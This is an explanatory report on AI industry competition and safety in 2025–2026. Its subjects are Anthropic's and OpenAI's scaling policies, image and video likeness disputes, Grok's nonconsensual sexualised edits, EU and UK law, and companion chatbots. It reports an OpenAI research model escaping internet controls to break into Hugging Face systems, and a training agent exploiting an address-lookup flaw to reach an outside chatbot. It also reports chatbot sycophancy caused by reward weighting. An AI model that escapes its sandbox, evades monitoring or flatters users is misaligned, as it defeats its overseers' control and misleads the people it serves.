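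Anthropic stated the competitive reason most bluntly. It mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, and one of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Neither remark concerned a consumer app. Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and programmers, and its policy compares models' capabilities and safeguards, not how many users they have.

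The new policy has conditions of its own:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If rivals are less careful | It may lower required safeguards but must stay above the rival's | It may argue that its models add little to the danger |
| What it must publish | That it has made the change, with information to support it | How it compares with rivals, what the benefits are and how it has pressed for regulation |
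| Who approves | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and an independent trust if the argument is decisive |
| If rivals are more careful | No duty under the clause | It must match them, delaying its most capable models if necessary |

The rule in the last row improves on OpenAI's because a rival's caution could make Anthropic more cautious. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic also promised to delay a highly capable model if it was clearly in the lead, but only for as long as it believed the lead was significant. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race model, a front-runner's caution shrinks with its lead, and Anthropic, a front-runner, wrote that relationship into its policy.

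Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety gave the change as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Anthropic's own text partly supports the critics. The company admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused and laxer rivals raced on, "has not yet arisen". It had also met its existing safeguards without unreasonable burden. So it withdrew the promise before it had become very burdensome, when keeping it for longer might have shown whether rivals would respond. On the other hand, a pledge that a company expects to break is worse than an honest plan, and Anthropic did hold back its Mythos-class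 models from February to June that year without any duty to pause. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though competitors cannot rely on a pause that is optional.

### OpenAI slows down

The strongest evidence of movement the other way comes from OpenAI, after an accident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

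On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

OpenAI's framework arguably required it to do more. For Critical models, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued work that met its new controls. This complied with the framework only if the new controls counted as that specification. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August it was still promising the update.

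Even so, the restraint delayed training and raised computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Neither August announcement cited a competitor's behaviour as a reason for weaker safeguards.

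OpenAI had nevertheless released Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after raising the alarm. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This pause affected only sales, and OpenAI made it because it was short of computing power.

The second training pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training used a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had said that staff should pause training if they couldn't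 dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. The incident may not have ranked that high, but the delay was still worrying. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had resumed frontier AI training without internet access. It also reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had just found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

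### New reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI also changed what has to happen before work continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators write, but for now it calls that an aspiration.

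In November OpenAI described a staged process in which a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A model used by staff has access to OpenAI's source code and internal messages, so it must first pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it. This answers the 2025 complaints better than a longer test just before launch would have, since a model can do damage long before customers see it. But OpenAI did not commit to a minimum number of days for any of the reviews.

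OpenAI also brought in outsiders in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups that would work on site. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier, giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. Both companies had just had embarrassing incidents with their own agents, which is enough to explain the arrangements. If OpenAI was also following Anthropic's example, this would be the kind of race to the top that Anthropic hoped for.

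OpenAI attributes these changes to Astra's hacking ability and its own models' escapes, and doesn't mention any rival's consumer product. These safeguards against catastrophe got stronger during a year of fierce competition, which counts against the view that racing always weakens them. But they are only weeks or months old, so it's too early to conclude that they won't be weakened later.

### When restraint looks like collusion

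Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reported. On 18 September, a week after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

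American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For customers, an agreement among four firms to hold back better products is much like an agreement to raise prices. But the plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. Public statements by several chief executives that AI is moving too fast are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when their companies kept releasing models every few weeks.

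The suit could do harm even if it fails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance alone seems sensible for sharing test results, but it might not be enough for an agreement to delay products, which is the part customers would notice.

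Despite the threat, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic had said in February that it could not make such a promise alone.

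Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published his company's figures on that measure four days later and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because OpenAI had just paused that type of training twice.

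## Image and video generators and the use of people's likenesses, 2025 to 2026

In mid-2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected uploaded photographs of realistic faces and blocked likenesses of public figures. By the end of 2025, several leading image generators would edit a photograph of a stranger to change the person's clothes. The tools had improved, but the companies had also changed their approach to consent. Some asked people before using their faces (opt-in), some used them unless people objected (opt-out), and X, Elon Musk's social network, offered neither option.

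### ChatGPT starts drawing public figures

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into its GPT-4o model. It followed instructions much better than earlier tools, and people were soon turning family photographs into images in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films. OpenAI said more than 130 million users made over 700 million images in just over a week.

The company relaxed its rules on the day of the launch. Perrigo, in *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI's Trump-Era Shift*, describes what users could newly do:

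- depict adult public figures, unless the person had joined an opt-out list
- change a person's body or ethnic features, with requests such as "make this person heavier"
- make hate symbols such as swastikas for educational or cultural purposes
- make more images that some people would find offensive, "within reason", as Sam Altman put it

OpenAI promised tighter protections for children. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that the company also kept blocking prompts that named an artist but allowed the styles of studios, which is why users could make the Ghibli-style pictures.

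Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in a blog post why the company had moved away from blanket refusals. She said they had blocked harmless requests, and that refusing to make someone look heavier implied that being heavy was offensive. She wanted a narrower focus on real-world harm, and thought employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This is a good argument for allowing a swastika in a history lesson, but it is weaker for images of public figures, because an opt-out list protects only people who know it exists. A politician who doesn't want to appear in fake photographs would also have to object to each company separately.

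The generator's popularity can't have caused these changes, since OpenAI made them before anyone had used it. The Decoder suggests that competition played a part, because Musk's company xAI placed almost no restrictions on images in its Grok 3 chatbot. Perrigo gives more weight to politics, since Donald Trump had returned to the White House and OpenAI wanted good relations with his allies, who accused technology companies of censorship.

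The timing fits a political motive better than a competitive one. xAI had let users make realistic pictures of politicians since August 2024, and OpenAI did not follow for seven months. In February 2025, about three weeks after Trump's inauguration, OpenAI also rewrote its guide to how its models should behave, putting more emphasis on intellectual freedom. That change covered written answers as well, so a rival's image tool is a poor explanation for it. But Musk was advising Trump while running xAI, so pleasing the administration and matching a rival would have looked much the same from outside. Or Jang and her colleagues may simply have believed what she wrote.

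Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, welcomed the new rules. Willison argued that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, its rules imposed one city's values on everybody, but that this was no longer true with many capable developers around the world. This competition also makes strict rules less useful, since a user whom OpenAI refuses can go elsewhere. OpenAI added this marginal-risk argument to its safety framework three weeks later.

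### Sora asks the living for permission

Six months later, OpenAI chose a stricter rule for video. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, and an app where people could scroll through one another's videos.

Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, on 25 September, five days before Sora. Meta therefore can't have copied Sora, and OpenAI could hardly have built an app in that time. Both companies were more likely imitating TikTok. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman made himself learn TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora.

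OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes several limits at launch. Access was by invitation, users could not upload any video or most photorealistic images of people, and OpenAI applied stricter moderation to content involving minors. Living people, including public figures, could appear in a Sora video only if they had created a "cameo" by recording a short clip of their face and voice. They chose who could use it and could later withdraw permission or delete videos that included them.

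In six months, OpenAI had gone from letting public figures opt out of appearing in pictures to requiring that they opt in to appearing in videos. A plausible reason is that a talking video deceives people more easily than a cartoonish picture. OpenAI was also now running the feed where the videos would spread, so it would have had more trouble blaming someone else for them.

The controls failed to keep the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice out of Sora videos, although he had never opted in. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, in which it expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

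### Cartoon characters and dead celebrities

Sora launched with weaker rules for copyrighted characters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported just before the launch that OpenAI was telling studios they would have to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Users quickly filled the feed with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu.

On 3 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been hearing from rights holders and would give them more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, publicly demanded action three days later, too late to explain the reversal, though its members may have complained privately. A studio has much less to sell if people can already use its characters for free by default. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters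 for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

OpenAI had also deliberately allowed videos of historical figures. There is a reasonable case for this, since filmmakers can usually portray a dead president without asking the family. But people used Sora to make demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Robin Williams's daughter asked strangers to stop sending her videos of her father. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same.

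In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close Sora, and the product ended on 26 April. Constantin reports that Sora used too much computing power, so the closure doesn't count as a withdrawal for safety reasons, even though it removed every risk the app posed. The closure also ended the Disney deal and the most thorough consent system that any large AI company had built for the use of people's faces.

### Seedance 2.0

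ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A filmmaker posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop and said he had made it with a two-line prompt. The Motion Picture Association objected within a day or so, and Disney and Paramount sent legal demands. On 16 February, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against the unauthorised use of characters and likenesses.

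ByteDance had already suspended one Seedance feature after a Chinese technology reviewer found that the model could convincingly imitate his voice from a photograph of his face, without any recording. It also stopped users from supplying pictures of real people as references. When it began adding the model to its CapCut video editor outside China in March, it blocked videos based on images of real faces.

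ByteDance had released the first Seedance in June 2025, three months before Sora 2, so it was not a newcomer rushing to copy OpenAI. But it launched a later version without adequate protections for characters or actors, four months after Sora had gone through nearly the same dispute over both. ByteDance may have concluded that OpenAI's mistakes had done Sora little harm, since the app had gained a million downloads in under five days and OpenAI had then signed a contract with Disney.

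### Grok undresses strangers

In December 2025, xAI made it easy for X users to edit other people's pictures with its chatbot, Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would often post the altered picture publicly under the original. NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that these edits drew wide attention late that month. The victims included children and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children.

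Three groups measured how much of this material there was:

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | More than 20,000 Grok images | Over half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | A sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |
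| *The New York Times* | About 4.4 million images posted over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |

The first result comes from *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). People often misstate the best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children. The Center found roughly 100 such images in a sample of 20,000, or 0.5%, and applied that rate to the full 4.6 million. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate could be too high or too low, and a sexualised picture of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even so, each count puts the total number of sexualised images at well over a million in less than two weeks.

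X's first response, in place by 9 January 2026, was to restrict image generation to paying subscribers, although NPR found that other users could still make a few such pictures before X asked them to pay $8 a month. xAI said the restriction would stop anonymous abuse, and a payment does make a user easier to trace. But it did not stop the pictures, and it gave people who wanted them a reason to subscribe. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the restriction "insulting".

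Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user, paying or not. It also stopped Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear for users in places where such pictures are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about a month.

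These dates strongly suggest that governments forced the change. Musk had spent the previous week arguing that other companies' tools could do the same thing and that the pressure was a form of censorship, but X made the change within four days of the first national block.

### What the new limits missed

X's announcement applied to Grok on X but did not mention Grok's separate app or website. The part about generating new images depended on local law, so a woman's protection varied with the country the user was in.

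Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) notes that Grok produced such images even when users said explicitly that the people pictured had not consented. In a second round some days later, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, so its safeguards had perhaps improved a little but still failed about two times in three.

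Musk's complaint about other tools was partly true. Google released the image model Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's image generator in December, and *Wired* found that people were using both to put women in bikinis. But when Reuters gave near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. Determined users could get round the rivals' filters, but Grok produced such images on request and posted them where the victim and her followers would see them.

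xAI had therefore fallen below the industry's baseline on sexual images without dragging it down. Nothing in these tests suggests that OpenAI, Google or Meta loosened its filters to match Grok.

### Was xAI trying to catch up?

In a lawsuit, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses the company behind Grok of removing standard safeguards "to push its lagging product, Grok, to tens of millions of new users". The accusation fits the idea that firms take more risks when they have fallen behind, but it comes from someone who is trying to win a case.

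Rivalry may well explain why xAI added photo editing in December, just after Google and OpenAI had improved theirs. It explains the lack of safeguards less well, because Grok had lacked them for a long time. In May 2025, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that Grok responded to "take off her clothes", and that summer xAI introduced a "spicy mode" in its separate app. According to the Virginia complaint, xAI had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. xAI was already using permissiveness to set itself apart from its rivals, without pressure from a new hit product.

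The company also had only two or three people on Grok's safety team for most of 2025, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Vergnolle. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter, or roughly 28 to 42 million users per team member. Estimates of Grok's audience vary, but the team would seem too small under any plausible estimate.

### The cases so far

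Almost eleven months after the scandal, the official investigations in Britain, the European Union and California were all still undecided.

| Authority | First step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Open, with no findings |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation on 14 January | No public result |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Undecided |
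| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Both suits pending |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but its case is limited in scope. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom could investigate how X handled the spread of the images but not Grok's creation of them, because the relevant offence was not yet in force. On 3 February, Ofcom also concluded that xAI, which built Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two weeks later, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X using Ofcom-controlled accounts.

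Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then stopped examining X's duties to children, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. It acknowledged that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The investigation has therefore made children somewhat less likely to see pornography on X, but Ofcom has not yet reached a decision about the images in which Grok undressed people.

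The European case might set a more useful precedent. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers whether X should have sent regulators a special risk assessment of Grok before adding it to the platform. If the answer is yes, large platforms in Europe will have to complete a safety review before launching a feature like this, even if a rival has already launched one.

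Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published treated Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X believed its controls were working. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a system closely tied to it, so X had no right to leave it out. Otherwise, a platform could avoid assessing its most dangerous feature by calling it a separate product.

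The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but not over Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the fine followed a two-year investigation and concerned matters such as X's blue check marks. The US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have the fine annulled, which suggests how much political opposition a second fine could face.

In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after announcing his investigation. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, had seen no further news of the investigation by 23 November. Virginia and Oregon have gone further by suing X and SpaceX, which has owned X and xAI since February, for damages and stronger safeguards over sexualized images. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, so 10,000 proven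 violations would cost $25 million. SpaceX could easily afford that, so the safeguards would matter more. The company replied that such material is "abhorrent" and that the authorities should prosecute the people who try to make it.

Private plaintiffs were quicker. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a class action in March, eight months before either state filed. That same month, about two months after the Commission opened its investigation, Offlimits, a Dutch group that works against online sexual abuse, won a binding order against xAI and X. The Amsterdam District Court ordered them to stop Grok from generating non-consensual nude images or pay daily penalties.

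### Meta tries opting everyone in

On 7 July 2026, Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, in its Meta AI app. Users could type the name of any public Instagram account, and the tool would base new pictures on that account's posts. Anyone who did not want this had to find the setting and turn it off, according to Hall's *Meta removes feature that let users generate AI images* (2026).

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July but kept the rest of the generator. It said that the feature had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*) and that it had wanted to give people control. But that control helped only people who heard about it in time, and most people with public accounts had agreed to let strangers look at their photographs, not make new ones.

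An opt-in rule would have avoided the dispute. Meta probably chose an opt-out rule because an opt-in library starts almost empty, whereas an opt-out library contains every public account on the first day. Meta was also entering a crowded market late, so it had an obvious motive to use Instagram's photographs, which OpenAI and Google could not match. No leaked plan confirms that Meta reasoned this way.

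Meta made this choice nine months after OpenAI had asked people for permission in Sora and six months after the Grok scandal, which suggests that neither OpenAI's good example nor X's bad one had led Meta to adopt the norm of consent. Instagram users enforced the norm after the launch by complaining.

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, puts the episode alongside a Google Earth feature that lasted one day. Quick withdrawals are better than slow ones, but the companies took very different amounts of time to back down:

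| Feature | Who objected | Time from launch to first retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Sora's copyrighted characters | Studios and other rights holders | 3 days |
| Muse Image's use of Instagram accounts | Instagram users | 3 days |
| Seedance 2.0's characters and likenesses | Studios and actors | Less than 2 weeks |
| Sora's videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | His estate | 16 days |
| Grok's edits of strangers' photographs | Victims, then governments | About 2 weeks to a charge, 3 to a filter |

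The people harmed most seriously waited longest for a real safeguard. Five cases from four companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and Musk is unusually willing to fight regulators. Still, it makes sense that a company would respond faster to a studio that can sue it or license characters to it than to a woman whose photograph someone else has altered and who may not be a customer.

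### Which European labels now apply

Labels deal with deception, and they do so whether or not the person in the picture agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act contains several labelling duties, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) set out the dates:

| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
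|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose that a realistic image, video or recording is a deepfake | Those who use AI to make it | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-made content | Providers of systems released on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
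| The same | Providers of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The four-month extension covered only the hidden marks on output from older systems. GPT-4o's image generator, Grok, Seedance 2.0 and Muse Image all came out before August, so the December deadline applied to any of them offered in Europe. Sora had closed by then. Breaking these rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

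The Commission published guidelines on 20 July, along with a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* points out that it is still unclear when an individual creator has to disclose a deepfake. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, which covers much of what people did with Grok. The labelling requirement therefore probably applies to an influencer who earns money from her videos but not to a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate for fun.

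A label would be little comfort to the classmate. People on X could already tell that Grok had made the bikini pictures, because Grok's account posted them.

### New laws against sexual deepfakes

Some of the law on sexual deepfakes predates the scandal. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. So in January 2026, a person who posted such an image could already be prosecuted, but federal law did not yet require X to remove it within 48 hours of a request.

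Britain's Parliament had likewise already passed an offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake, but ministers did not say they would bring it into force immediately until after the Grok case. Simmons & Simmons explain that the offence applies even if nobody shares the picture. The government also confirmed plans to criminalise the supply of "nudification" tools, which remove people's clothes from photographs. The Grok case seems to have sped up the introduction of the existing offence and added to the pressure for the new one.

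In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures apply across the industry, so they could raise the baseline for safety even if the case against X fails. But they won't cover every image generator. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that many chatbots fall wholly or partly outside the Online Safety Act, which covers them only if they let users interact, search the web or produce pornography.

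The European Union went furthest, banning AI nudification and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban was part of the AI Omnibus, a law mostly meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, had not included the nudification ban, and legislators added it after the Grok scandal. The Omnibus also delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

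The EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It applies to companies that offer these systems and to those that use them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, compared with up to €60 million for a labelling offence.

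The EU ban's definition may leave out much of what Grok did. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini seems to show neither. Most of the images that caused the scandal were degrading because the women shown had not agreed to them, and a rule based on anatomy will miss some of these images.

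Enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the European Union a day after the ban began, though one day is too short a time to judge enforcement. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

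Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act against X. She is right that a second law will not deter a company that has yet to face a decision on Grok under the first. But the older law targets the platforms that spread these images, and its strictest duties apply only to the largest of them. A small website that digitally undresses people for a fee and leaves its customers to share the results elsewhere faced much less risk under it.

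## Companion chatbots and protections for teenagers, 2022 to 2026

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend, a lover or someone from a cartoon, and people use it mainly for company. The first popular one, Replika, came out in 2017 and gave each user a virtual friend. Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, let people invent characters and talk to the ones others had made. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after executives there refused to release their chatbot.

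Character.AI's active users average about 120 minutes a day, according to a court declaration described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). An estimate from late 2025 was lower, at 70 to 80 minutes, which is still a lot for any app. By March 2024, eight of the 50 most used generative AI apps were companions, according to Contrary Research.

In February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, objecting that the app had no real age check and could give children sexual replies. Around the same time, Replika removed erotic role-play for all users, many of whom reacted as if they had lost a partner. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. A firm that adds safeguards to a companion chatbot late has to take something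 away from users who have become attached to it, which gives the firm a strong reason to delay.

### Meta and xAI follow

In September 2023 Meta released 28 AI characters, some with the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg. It dropped the celebrities the next summer and let users build their own characters, much as Character.AI did.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that competition had led Meta to loosen its chatbot rules. At a hackers' conference in 2023, Meta's chatbot was better behaved but duller than its rivals. Managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious, and Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Employees recalled Zuckerberg saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this.

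These employees were anonymous, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. But the story gives a specific order of events, and it fits Meta's earlier experience with the cautious and unpopular BlenderBot. If it's right, Meta began with a stricter product and relaxed it because the restrictions were hurting it against rivals. No single hit seems to have been the cause, since Zuckerberg was comparing chatbots in general with social networks he had missed out on.

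xAI added companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known was Ani, an animated woman that played a jealous girlfriend and wore less as the user's affection score rose. xAI was years behind Replika and Character.AI, and it entered the market with sexual content that its larger rivals had mostly avoided, as it did later with Grok's images.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

General chatbots also became more like companions, partly by accident. After a model learns to write from huge amounts of text, its developer trains it further with rewards. Software scores the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If the score depends partly on whether users approve, the model may learn to please them even when that makes its answers less helpful, which researchers call sycophancy.

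Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, the total score combines the quality of the answer with the approval it is likely to get:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. The developer has only changed a weight, and praise now beats criticism.

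Something similar happened with GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update, and users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT called absurd business ideas brilliant and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change looked helpful alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

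OpenAI's update had passed its standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the expert testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the new version, the same thing the training had rewarded too heavily. *The New York Times* later reported that people in the trial were more likely to come back each day, which a company with 500 million weekly users would normally count as a success.

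OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the numbers looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early. These measures improved review but didn't change the commercial incentive, because a warm chatbot still kept people talking.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The New York Times* reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the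 year.

In this case, at least, the evidence directly links competition to the pressure on a safeguard. But the original flattery has a simpler explanation, because any firm that trains a chatbot to win approval could have made the same mistake. OpenAI was updating the market-leading chatbot, and no rival had just had a hit with a sycophantic one.

### What Meta allowed with children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

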